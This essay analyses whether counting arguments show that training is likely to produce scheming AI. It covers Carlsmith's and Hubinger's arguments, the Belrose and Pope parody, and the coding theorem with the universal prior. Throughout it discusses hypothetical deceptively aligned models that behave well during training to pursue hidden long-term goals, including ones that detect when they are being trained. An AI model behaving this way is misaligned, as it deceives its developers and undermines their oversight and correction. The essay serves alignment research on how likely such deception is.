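# Do Counting Arguments for Misaligned Goals Survive the Coding Theorem?

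## What a counting argument for misaligned goals claims

A counting argument for misaligned goals is the inference that an AI will probably end up with a goal its developers didn't intend, because there are far more of these misaligned goals than intended ones. Writers on AI safety use this reasoning mostly to set a starting estimate when they lack direct evidence about the goals that training produces. The question is whether misaligned goals are more probable because there are more of them.

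Counting the possible outcomes gives the odds of each one if the selection process treats them all alike, as a lottery draw does. A count alone doesn't give the odds when the process favors some outcomes. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, yet people build working cars every day because they don't arrange the parts at random. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) credits the car example to Ben Garfinkel.

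Training determines which goal, if any, an AI ends up with. Current systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas for turning inputs into outputs. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters, and a large network can have a trillion or more. Developers start the parameters at random values, score the network's outputs, and use a procedure called gradient descent to shift the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this many times. Nobody has to write a goal into the network. If the finished network pursues one, it does so because of parameter values that happened to score well.

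Usually many different networks would score equally well in training. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could sort by colour or by shape, and its training score would be the same either way. Swapping the colours after training shows that it sorts by colour every time. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, where a function is the full pairing of inputs with outputs. The bias is harder to test for goals than for colours and shapes, because an AI that behaves well only to win trust it can exploit later looks the same during training as an AI with the intended goal. Counting arguments are an attempt to say something about the bias despite this difficulty.

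### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith wrote *Scheming AIs* at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to estimate how likely training is to produce a schemer, meaning an AI that behaves well in training as a means to a different, longer-term goal. In one of his examples, a network is rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. His "strict counting argument" has four steps.

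1. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. It must want gold coins in this episode, or something that nearly always coincides with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything, so long as it wants it beyond the episode: paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
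4. So, other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

Step 2 holds only if playing along in training is a good way to gain power later, and Carlsmith spends a long part of the report on doubts about that. The argument is also narrower than the general worry about misaligned goals, because a network can be misaligned without scheming. One example is a network that has only encountered coins and whose goal is to get round gold things.

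Carlsmith declines to go from step 3 to step 4. He points out that the most natural way to justify the move is to assume that gradient descent selects among high-reward models as if uniformly at random. But schemers differ from other models in ways that could affect which model is selected. For instance, they have to do extra reasoning to work out that collecting coins serves their real aim, which may lower their reward. One could instead treat all the models as equally likely because we don't know which ones training favours. Carlsmith responds with the example of Bob, who has gone out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and no others. The chance that he chose Chinese is 10 in 11 if we treat every restaurant as equally likely, but 1 in 2 if we treat the two cuisines as equally likely. If Bob loves Mexican food, both figures are wrong. When he knows nothing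 about Bob's tastes, Carlsmith leans towards treating the cuisines as equally likely, though he doesn't think the number of restaurants is irrelevant, since more restaurants means a wider range of quality.

The size of the ratio between schemer-like goals and other goals decides very little on its own. Carlsmith considers an invented ratio of $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, or about $10^{30}$ to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and his understanding is that training a model with more than a trillion parameters might well take over a million steps. This doesn't show that training would use any of those steps to remove schemers. If a schemer already earns full reward, its score gives gradient descent nothing to correct.

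The argument that Carlsmith does endorse is looser. He calls it the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, without some further story about why training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

Carlsmith calls this argument "unprincipled and informal" but says it moves him anyway. He puts the probability at about 25 percent that ordinary training of a goal-directed, somewhat better than human AI that understands its own situation would produce a schemer, and something like this argument accounts for a good part of that estimate. The number of goals still matters, because he would not give similar weight to the idea that a model performs well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises. That idea involves only one odd goal, while very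 many goals lead to scheming.

The argument's haziness makes it hard to check as well as hard to refute easily. "Substantial weight" means a probability of unspecified size, and having many ways to become a schemer raises that probability only if training spreads probability across those ways to some degree.

### Hubinger's three kinds of model

Hubinger argues for a stronger conclusion, that deception is the likely default, partly with a counting argument. He borrows a comparison from Buck Shlegeris about people who follow the Bible for different reasons. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

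A network could behave perfectly in training for any of three reasons. It could have the intended goal built in. Its goal could point to the intended one, so that it works out what the developers want and does that. Or it could have any long-term goal at all and understand that it had better act as the developers want for now. Hubinger calls these models internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned, and the deceptively aligned model is what Carlsmith means by a schemer. According to the counting argument, there is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal built in, there are several ways to point to it, and a huge number of long-term goals would lead a model to act as the developers want during training.

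So far Hubinger's argument is close to the strict one, but he then changes what he compares. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for achieving things in it, and a goal. All three kinds of model need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ in how long a description the goal needs. The intended goal may need a long description, and a pointer to it a somewhat shorter one. "Gold coins, for ever" is short however complicated the training task becomes. Hubinger compares only the simplest goal of each kind. He grants that this differs from counting the whole class, but argues that under a simplicity-weighted prior the simplest member is a good stand-in for its class. He doesn't claim to know how large the schemers' advantage is. Ten bits, or odds of about a thousand to one, might be easy to overcome, while ten thousand bits could mean redesigning training. He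 also thinks schemers are at a disadvantage on speed because they do extra reasoning, but he doubts this will be enough to prevent them.

Carlsmith accepts that schemers may have simpler goals but doubts that this matters much, because any capable model must already represent ideas such as honesty and reward. A goal then adds only the complexity of pointing to one of them. Even the full representation of a concept seems small to him. If 1 percent of a trillion-parameter model goes to 10,000 such concepts, each takes a million parameters, or a millionth of the model's capacity. Whether that is small depends on the prior, though. Under a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit of description, a difference of a million bits would be decisive.

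### Why "more" needs a prior

In *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment?*, Xu (2020) treated the count as shifting the burden of proof. Xu argued that a random model that pursues the training objective is likely to be deceptive, so anyone who expects a different kind of model must show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) systematically favours it. This raises the question of what "random" means here.

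The 2026 post *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show that "random" means nothing until someone specifies how the sampling works. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how they choose the line. It is 1/3 if they pick the line's two ends uniformly around the circle, 1/2 if they pick a point uniformly along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint uniformly over the disc.

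A commenter on the post objected that almost any probability distribution over goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless someone builds very specific information into it. The author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. The author argued that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA that could produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs easily. This is a fair warning about counts, but it isn't evidence that training selects for friendly goals the way evolution selected for legs, and the author doesn't claim it is.

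Each argument therefore requires a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possibility before taking the training data into account. The prior probability of a class is the sum of its members' probabilities. A thousand goals with a probability of one in a million each add up to one in a thousand, so a single goal with a probability of one in ten is more likely than all of them together. The strict argument requires a prior with equal probabilities. The hazy one requires something between equal probabilities for models and equal probabilities for classes, but Carlsmith doesn't say where in that range. Hubinger's requires a prior that favours short descriptions. Equal probabilities may not be possible because, as Carlsmith notes, the space of possible goals seems to be infinite and so requires a measure (a rule for assigning sizes to sets) instead of a literal count.

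### A prior made of programs

The best-known prior that favours short descriptions comes from the theory of computation. A program is a string of bits, 0s and 1s, that instructs a computer, and a universal machine is a computer that can run any program. In *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, Gács imagines tossing a coin to choose each bit that such a machine reads. The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect from the bits alone when a program is complete. Any particular 20-bit program then has a chance of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, of coming up.

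The algorithmic probability of an object $x$, written $m(x)$, is the chance that a program made of fair coin flips outputs $x$ and stops. To get it, add the chances of all the programs that do so:

$$m(x) = \sum_{p \text{ outputs } x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The description length of $x$, or Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest of those programs. The universal prior gives each object its algorithmic probability. Both quantities depend on the reference machine, which is the universal machine chosen. Switching machines changes $K(x)$ by at most a fixed number of bits for every $x$, though Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when that number is small enough to ignore.

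A string of a million zeros and the record of a million coin flips are equally likely results of tossing a fair coin, but the universal prior gives the zeros a far higher probability. A program that prints a million zeros is short, say 200 bits on some reference machine, and that program alone gives the zeros a probability of at least $2^{-200}$. The flips almost certainly have no pattern that would allow a short program, so a program for them has to contain them more or less in full. There are too few short programs to produce most strings, and fewer than one in a thousand of all million-bit strings has a program shorter than 999,990 bits.

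The flips can't make up the difference by having an enormous number of long programs, because by Levin's coding theorem $-\log_2 m(x)$ equals $K(x)$ up to a constant that does not depend on $x$. As Gács puts it informally, "if an object has many long descriptions then it has a short one".

The coding theorem could undermine a counting argument. Suppose someone argues that a misaligned goal is likely because a vast number of programs would produce it. By the theorem, that goal also has a short program, so its many programs and its simplicity count as only one reason to expect it. And the elaborate goals that make up most of the count each need a long description, so each gets almost no probability. But the theorem might also support the argument, because it relates a weighted count of programs to a probability without assuming that all goals are equally likely. If "gold coins, for ever" has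 a shorter description than the intended goal, it starts with a higher probability.

The theorem applies to a single object with many programs, but there are many misaligned goals, and a set of objects can be probable even when each member is improbable. For example, an instruction to copy out the next million bits might take about 200 bits, as might a program that prints a million zeros. Whatever bits the coin supplies next, the copy instruction outputs a million-bit string, which is nearly always patternless. So the patternless strings together are roughly as probable as the million zeros.

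The first step in testing a counting argument is to establish what it counts, because a similar count of functions would "prove" that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new. The next steps are to convert programs to probability, compare whole classes, and consider goals that may not be finite objects of the kind the theorem covers. The last steps are to account for the goals that training data rule out and to check whether real networks, both at random settings and after training, favour simple functions as the universal prior does.

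## Decide what is being counted: functions, programs or network parameters

Someone who says that one kind of network outnumbers another could be counting functions, parameter settings or programs. A program here is the network rewritten as ordinary code. Many programs compute the same function, and so do many parameter settings, so a class of networks can make up nearly all of one count and a negligible part of another.

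### The parody about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, built an argument with the same structure as Carlsmith's strict one but a conclusion known to be false. Their argument is about overfitting, which means matching the training data while doing badly on new inputs. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, but a network that overfits can do almost anything with them. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and the conclusion is that, other things equal, gradient descent should produce one.

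Their numbers come from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add 4-digit numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 9,999, which makes 100 million possible problems, and every answer is one of the 19,999 whole numbers from 0 to 19,998. A function here is a table with one answer for each problem, so the number of functions is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

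About $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ tables give the right answers to all 992 training problems, and exactly one of them is addition. A table picked at random from the rest gets each unseen problem right with a chance of 1 in 19,999, so it would answer about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million correctly. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of tables that get more than half of the unseen problems right, and their software rounded it to zero. A rough estimate by hand is one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$.

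Trained networks generalise to problems outside the training set, so the count gives the wrong answer by a very large margin. It also gets the effect of size wrong. A larger network can compute more functions, most of them bad, so by this count it should do worse on new inputs. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually do better and never do worse, at least when developers scale the starting values and the learning rate to the width.

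Networks can compute the bad functions, though ordinary training doesn't find them, so we can't defend the count by supposing otherwise. Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by rewarding networks for poor answers on a held-out set of examples. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new data. They also lay close, in parameter space, to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 percent.

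### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome equal probability unless there is some reason to favour one. Coins and dice fit this rule only because people make them that way. Even then, the probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A falling die can turn to any angle, and if every angle were equally likely, dice would end up balanced on their corners much of the time. At the other extreme, counting only two outcomes, that an event happens or that it doesn't, gives every event a probability of one half.

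Bertrand's paradox has the same source. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one spreads probability evenly over the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint.

The 2026 post that applied this paradox to AI safety compares the choice of what to count to a map projection. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and a count of goals can also badly distort proportions because it simplifies something much more complicated.

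According to Belrose and Pope, most philosophers think the principle of indifference is false. They cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who calls that "probably the dominant response" to the paradoxes but would rather restrict the principle than drop it. Huemer would apply it only to the variables that explain the others. A network's parameters explain its answers, not the other way round, so his rule counts against spreading probability evenly over tables of answers. Belrose and Pope reject the principle everywhere, even with this restriction, and they make the same objection to Carlsmith's hazy counting argument, since there are also "lots of ways" to overfit.

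Carlsmith replied that giving overfitting substantial weight might have been quite reasonable before anyone had the evidence. Belrose and Pope's own account supports him. They say that people commonly expected networks with more parameters than data points to overfit, and they cite a popular 2006 textbook that illustrates the danger with curves drawn through a few points. Carlsmith also doubted that the evidence should leave anyone confident that scheming is unlikely, when nobody knows which goals training favours.

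That second point seems right, because the evidence on overfitting comes mostly from new examples that resemble the training examples, and a schemer would do well on those too. The addition result is very strong evidence against giving every function equal probability, but much weaker evidence for Belrose and Pope's own estimate of perhaps a 0.1 percent chance or less that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems. They also base that estimate on claims about what networks learn easily.

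### Counting programs

Hubinger replied that functions were the wrong thing to count. He posed a puzzle about data points on a straight line. A learner with a universal prior could learn the line or memorise the points one by one.

1. There is only one way to implement the line.
2. A memoriser can do whatever it likes away from the data, so there are a great many ways to memorise.
3. So memorising has more total probability than the line.
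4. So the learner will memorise.

Belrose and Pope think the mistake is in step 3, which turns a number of ways into a probability. Hubinger thinks that step is fine and that step 1 is false. A huge number of programs draw the same line. A programmer can write the calculation differently, or pad the shortest version with bits that never affect the output, such as comments or dead code.

Another commenter gave a numerical example, slightly simplified, in which a network is a one-megabyte file of code, or 8 million bits. If the file stores its training data in a lookup table that fills half a megabyte, the other 4 million bits can be anything, which gives $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ possible files. If it instead uses a simple algorithm that fits in one kilobyte, the remaining 999 kilobytes can be anything, which gives $2^{7{,}992{,}000}$. Files with the algorithm therefore outnumber files with the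 table by $2^{3{,}992{,}000}$ to one. More files contain the algorithm because it is shorter and leaves more room for padding, which is also why a count of programs tracks program length.

The same calculation applies to the addition problem. Storing one answer out of 19,999 takes about 14.3 bits, so storing all 992 takes about 14,200 bits. If a program for addition takes 100 bytes, or 800 bits, then programs that add outnumber programs that memorise by about $2^{13{,}400}$ to one in a file of any fixed length that has room for both. Counting functions with the same training data gave the opposite result by an overwhelming margin. A full table of answers takes about 179 megabytes whether it contains addition or noise, so weighting all tables equally does not favour addition for having a short rule.

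Counting programs doesn't rule out bad behaviour on new inputs, and the commenter didn't claim that it does. The free bits don't have to be comments. A file could run the sensible algorithm when some check indicates that it is in training, and otherwise do whatever the free bits specify. Such a file has fewer free bits than one that always runs the sensible algorithm, but only by the length of the check. If the check takes 100 bytes, these files are rarer by a factor of $2^{800}$, but if it takes one byte, the factor is only 256.

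For addition, the check would have to be long, because nothing simple separates the 992 training problems from the other hundred million. A schemer's check may not need to be long, because a capable AI may already have to understand its own situation to do its work, and a check that uses this understanding might add few bits. Nobody has measured how many bits it would add, and that number matters far more to the argument than the number of things a schemer might want.

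### Counting parameter settings

Gradient descent adjusts parameters rather than searching over programs, so parameter settings are the unit closest to what actually happens. They can also be literally counted because, as Carlsmith notes, a network on a real computer has only finitely many possible settings. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ of them.

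A huge number of parameter settings compute the same function. In a layer of 1,000 units of the same type, swapping two units along with all their connections changes the list of parameters but not the output. The units can be ordered in about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ ways, and reordering is only one source of duplicates. The parameter-function map takes each setting to the function it computes, and a function's share of the count depends on how many settings the map sends to it.

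Hubinger said he was very happy to count parameter settings, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it. One of the essay's two authors replied that the correct version would weight settings by the distribution from which developers draw the starting values, not equally, and that the author would no longer call this a counting argument. The disagreement is partly about words, but it is also substantive, because a probability taken from a known physical procedure needs no principle of indifference.

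A commenter on the 2026 post imagined going through every possible parameter setting of an absurdly large language model. Some fraction would produce a superintelligent model, and the commenter expected a vanishingly small fraction of those models to be friendly. The post's author thought this a more reasonable starting point than counting goals. Both fractions are guesses. What we know about the parameter-function map comes from experiments on much smaller networks.

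### Which count did the original arguments use?

Much of the 2024 discussion was about whether Belrose and Pope had refuted an argument anyone had made. Hubinger wrote that he had never believed in counting functions and usually thinks of his own argument as counting infinite strings of bits, the kind that a universal machine reads. One of the essay's authors thought the most natural reading was a count of functions, or more precisely of groups of functions corresponding to the same goal. The author added that the essay addressed the strongest version of the argument.

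Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* fits both accounts. He counts "essentially only one" model with exactly the intended goal built in. That can't be a count of parameter settings, given all those orderings, or of programs, by his own reply to the puzzle about the line. Yet in the same passage he asks how many bits it takes to pick out a model, and he measures simplicity by the length of the code for the algorithm in the network's weights. When a listener asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or parameters, Hubinger said that the two match closely but not quite one to one, and that he mostly means one or the other.

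Carlsmith's report leaves open what is being counted. He writes of whatever method of counting "individual models" makes schemers come out ahead. One commenter who had talked with him about the report thought this was deliberate, and that the argument was an outline to fill in with whichever inductive bias turns out to be right. But the parody fits the same outline. If we count functions, it leads to the conclusion that networks can't learn to add.

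The essay also objects to counting bit strings because a learner that uses the universal prior is an ideal that no computer can run, whereas gradient descent searches the parameters of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time. Hubinger answered that he used program length because it is simple to reason about, and that it is clearly wrong about networks in some respects. He objected that any formal account of networks has to predict that they generalise, and that one that predicts overfitting can't be trusted to predict anything else. He also agreed that little good formal analysis had been written down.

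The parody defeats the counting argument if functions are counted, but not if programs are. Whether programs are a good model of network parameters is a separate question, and one of the essay's authors had seen no version of the argument for schemers that started from the mathematics of actual networks.

### Is a goal something one can count?

Functions, programs and parameter settings are well defined, but a counting argument about goals also needs a rule for deciding which goal, if any, each one has.

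Belrose and Pope distinguish two views of what a goal is. Goal realism holds that a goal is a real component of the AI that explains what it does. On this view, the AI has something like a slot with "gold coins" written in it, and separate machinery for getting whatever is written there. Goal reductionism holds that an AI learns a collection of habits set off by different situations, and that we are summarising those habits when we talk about its goal. If realism is right, Huemer's rule might allow indifference over goals but not over behaviour, and the parody would no longer match the argument about schemers. If reductionism is right, goals are labels on groups of functions, and counting goals has the same problems as counting functions.

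Belrose and Pope favour reductionism. They argue that a separate slot for goals is inefficient, because machinery that could serve any goal has to keep information that the current goal never uses. They also imagine a hospital system with an explicit inner objective. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. As the number of plans grows, they expect the system to pick strange ones, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to pick plans to hack the server or blackmail the administrator, because the classifier wouldn't score those as safest. This is only a thought experiment, and a system that reasons about its own situation might behave differently. Still, it illustrates that finding an "objective" inside a system isn't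 enough to predict what the system will do.

One commenter gave the example of a chess program in reply. Someone could list its behaviours one by one, but "it is trying to win" is far shorter and predicts much the same moves. A goal can be useful as a compact description of a program even if the program has no slot that holds a goal.

Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness, in which the goal sits in a separate slot, from a messy kind in which habits, impulses and skills are tangled together. He suspects that people fall somewhere between the two. A person can reason through an unfamiliar task, but can also grab a cookie without having decided to. He thinks messy AIs could still be dangerous, as people can be, but messiness affects the count. Suppose an animal-rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for charity, and works beside someone who enjoys the job. The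 advocate will probably do it worse, because compassion interferes with the work. If an AI's values and abilities are mixed in this way, swapping one long-term goal for another could change its performance in training. The strict argument assumes that it wouldn't when it counts paperclips, staples and happiness as equally good routes to high reward.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle which goal an agent has

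We can't determine an AI's goal by watching what it does in every situation and choosing the simplest goal that explains its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the core of the proof doesn't depend on the observed agent being human.

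We can model an agent as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function scores every action in every state, and the planner turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each state. The pair fits an agent with policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function is part of some pair that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$. So even perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour cannot rule out any goal without an assumption about how well the agent plans.

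One would hope that a preference for short descriptions removes the silly pairs. It doesn't, because some of the silliest are among the shortest:

- The agent wants nothing (the reward is zero everywhere), and its planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.
- The agent wants only to take whatever action $\pi$ takes at each moment, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
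- The agent wants to avoid taking those actions, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

To build any of these, start from the shortest pair that fits, run it to get $\pi$, and repackage $\pi$ with a few extra instructions. If the repackaging takes at most $c$ bits, then

$$K(\text{silly pair}) \le K(\text{shortest pair that fits}) + c.$$

Reversing the sign of the reward works in the same way. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then $-p$ with $-R$ produces the same behaviour as $p$ with $R$, and the two descriptions differ in length by at most $c$ bits. A network that walks to gold coins might combine a reward for reaching coins with good planning, or a penalty for reaching them with exactly reversed planning. If $c$ is ten, a prior that halves with every bit can favour one description over the other by a factor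 of at most 1,024, and the proof doesn't establish which one the prior favours.

The result requires a "reasonable" reference machine on which $c$ is small, since one could always rig a machine to give the sensible pair a two-bit code. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the silly ones. They argue informally that an account of what a person wants has to say how strong each of the person's biases is, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. The result also concerns inference from behaviour alone, so a researcher who could read a network's internal workings would have more evidence.

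In a counting argument, the length of "the goal" therefore depends on which planner one assumes. Behaviour determines a length only for the whole policy, and one can shift bits between goal and planner almost at will. Hubinger avoids the problem with his three-part model, in which only the goal varies. He says in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that he doesn't necessarily expect real models to look like that, but the comparison of goal lengths depends on the assumption.

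### What to write down before going on

Anyone testing a counting argument should be able to fill in four things before doing any arithmetic.

1. The unit: functions, programs on a stated reference machine, or parameter settings of a stated network.
2. The weight each unit gets, even if the answer is "equal".
3. The rule that says which goal a unit has, including which situations outside training decide the matter.
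4. Whatever stays the same when the goal changes, such as knowledge of the world and skill at planning.

Hubinger's version counts programs and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. The programs share a world picture and a planning procedure but differ in the contents of their goal slot. Carlsmith's strict version uses equal weights and leaves unspecified what is being counted.

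A quick way to check the first two entries is to apply the same unit and weights to the 992 addition problems and see whether they predict that the network will learn to add. Programs weighted by length pass, because the rule for addition is shorter than a list of 992 answers. Equally weighted functions fail, so an argument about goals that uses them needs no further examination.

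## Turn the number of programs for one goal into a probability

A goal can be written as a finite text $x$ that states what the AI wants in some fixed notation. If a counting argument halves a program's weight for every extra bit, the probability of $x$ is the total weight of all the programs that output it. One short program could make this total large, and so could an enormous number of long ones, which are what counting arguments rely on. But by Levin's coding theorem, any text with enough long programs to make its total large also has a short one.

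### The coding theorem and its proof

There is a number $c$, the same for every $x$, such that

$$K(x) - c \;\le\; -\log_2 m(x) \;\le\; K(x).$$

The probability of $x$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$ and at most $2^c$ times that. *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) credits the result to a 1974 paper by Levin.

The right-hand inequality holds because the shortest program for $x$ is one of the programs that output $x$, so it alone contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the total. For example, a goal with a 100-bit program has a probability of at least $2^{-100}$.

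The left-hand inequality is harder to prove. Suppose $2^{20}$ programs, about a million, output $x$, and each is 1,020 bits long. Together they give $x$ a probability of $2^{20} \times 2^{-1020} = 2^{-1000}$, so by the theorem $x$ should have a program of about 1,000 bits. None of the million is that short, so the proof has to construct a new one. It does this by giving each object a codeword whose length matches its probability.

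1. Run every program in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever one stops, add its weight to a running total for whatever it output. The total for $x$ climbs towards $m(x)$, but nobody can tell how close it has come, because a slow program may still stop.
2. Each time the total for $x$ reaches a new power of two, say $2^{-k}$, reserve a fresh codeword of $k+1$ bits for $x$. If the total jumps past several powers at once, use only the largest.
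3. To decode a codeword, repeat steps 1 and 2 from the beginning until that codeword comes up, then output the object it belongs to.

The codewords have to be self-delimiting, as programs are, and it isn't obvious that there are enough of them. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and let each codeword occupy the numbers whose binary digits begin with it. The codeword 01 occupies the quarter of the line from 1/4 to 1/2, and a codeword of $l$ bits occupies a fraction $2^{-l}$. The codewords are self-delimiting if their stretches of the line don't overlap. If $2^{-k}$ is the largest power of two that the total for $x$ reaches, the codewords for $x$ take up at most

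$$2^{-(k+1)} + 2^{-(k+2)} + \dots = 2^{-k} \le m(x).$$

The probabilities of all objects add up to at most 1, so the line is long enough. Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin (2017), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*, prove that each stretch can be placed as its request arrives, without moving earlier ones. For example, if the first three requests are for 2 bits, 1 bit and 3 bits, they can be given the codewords 00, 1 and 010.

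Shen and colleagues compare this to allocating a computer's memory to processes that keep needing more, when nobody can free memory once it is in use. This restriction also explains the powers of two. If the total for $x$ grew in a thousand equal steps, and each step used a new stretch of the line as long as the total so far, $x$ would take up about 500 times its final probability and the line would run out.

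The last codeword for $x$ has $k+1$ bits, and $m(x)$ is at most $2^{-k+1}$, so the codeword is at most 2 bits longer than $-\log_2 m(x)$. The reference machine can imitate the decoder if a program begins with a fixed instruction of $d$ bits. Therefore $K(x) \le -\log_2 m(x) + 2 + d$, and we can take $c = d + 2$. In the example, $x$ has a program of at most $1{,}002 + d$ bits. This program may take very long to run, because it has to run all the other programs too, but the theorem doesn't limit running time.

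### Many programs imply a short one

Suppose $x$ has $N$ programs that are each $n$ bits long. Their combined weight is $N \times 2^{-n}$, which can't exceed $m(x)$, and $m(x)$ is at most $2^{c-K(x)}$. So

$$N \le 2^{\,n-K(x)+c}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad K(x) \le n - \log_2 N + c.$$

A goal with $2^{900}$ programs of 1,000 bits must have a program of at most $100 + c$ bits. Setting $n = K(x)$ also shows that a goal has at most $2^c$ shortest programs, so it can't get a high probability from having many programs tied for shortest.

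Gács gives a more precise count, in which $x$ has $2^{n-K(x,n)}$ programs of length $n$, up to a constant factor. Here $K(x,n)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs both $x$ and $n$. Specifying $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ extra bits, or 40 bits when $n$ is a million. A goal whose shortest program has 1,000 bits therefore has between $2^{998{,}960}$ and $2^{999{,}000}$ million-bit programs, again up to a constant factor.

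So a claim about the number of programs is nearly the same as a claim about simplicity. If goal A has $2^{100}$ times as many million-bit programs as goal B, then A's shortest description is 100 bits shorter, give or take 40 bits and a constant.

The formula also implies that a counting argument must show that a misaligned goal has a short description and that the intended goal does not. Writing down a short description is enough for the first, but the second is hard to show. Gács proves a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem for a close variant of $K$. If a set of axioms takes a certain number of bits to state, nobody can use it to prove that a particular object's complexity is much greater than that number, unless the axioms also prove something false. A claim that human values take, say, a billion bits to specify could still be true, and there could be good evidence for it.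 But it would have to rest on judgement, because we can't tell whether a particular billion-bit string has a short program from the fact that most don't.

### Does the universal prior count simplicity twice?

The universal prior gives a short program more weight. A short program also leaves more room for padding, so a simple output has more programs. In *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, Bushnaq asks whether the prior therefore rewards simplicity twice. (The Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed the idea in 1964.)

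Bushnaq's example is a 1,000-bit program that outputs a prediction $x_1$. Pad it with dead code until it is 2,000 bits long, and suppose it takes $g$ bits to mark where the padding starts and ends. That leaves $1{,}000 - g$ free bits, so there are $2^{1000-g}$ padded versions. Each has a weight of $2^{-2000}$, so the original and its padded versions together have a weight of

$$2^{-1000} + 2^{1000-g} \times 2^{-2000} = 2^{-1000}\left(1 + 2^{-g}\right).$$

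If the marking takes 10 bits, the padded versions raise the probability of $x_1$ by less than 0.1 percent. There are $2^{990}$ of them, but each is $2^{1000}$ times less likely than the original.

Padding can also have other lengths. Each length needs its own marker, and the markers must be self-delimiting too, so their weights add up to at most 1. Padding of this kind can therefore at most double the probability of $x_1$, even with every length included. Programs that compute $x_1$ by a quite different method also add to its probability, but the coding theorem limits the total increase from all programs to a factor of $2^c$.

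So the universal prior doesn't count simplicity twice. Bushnaq then asks what would happen without the weights. Suppose every program up to some maximum length $L$ has the same probability, however long it is. The 1,000-bit program has about $2^{L-1000-g}$ padded versions that fit under the limit. A rival prediction $x_2$ whose shortest program has 2,000 bits has about $2^{L-2000-g}$. The ratio is

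$$\frac{2^{L-1000-g}}{2^{L-2000-g}} = 2^{1000},$$

which is roughly the ratio that the universal prior gives. Bushnaq sets the limit at $10^{90}$ bytes, but 3,000 bits would give the same answer. At exactly 2,000 bits the rival fits only without padding, and the ratio is $2^{1000-g}$.

One commenter objected that any dead code added to the shorter program can also be added to the longer one, so the effect cancels. That is correct for the universal prior, which has no maximum length, so padding makes little difference there and the preference for simplicity comes from the weights on programs. Under a fixed length limit, the shorter program has 1,000 more free bits, and the whole preference comes from the larger number of programs this allows.

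Another reply addressed the suspicion that halving a program's weight for every bit of length is arbitrary. The number of programs grows exponentially with length, so the probability of a typical program has to shrink at least as fast or the total would exceed 1. In the commenter's words, "exponential decay is the least possible penalisation of length". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the halving was put in to favour simple hypotheses, but it applies only to typical programs. A prior can still give one particular million-bit program a probability of one half and divide the rest among the others.

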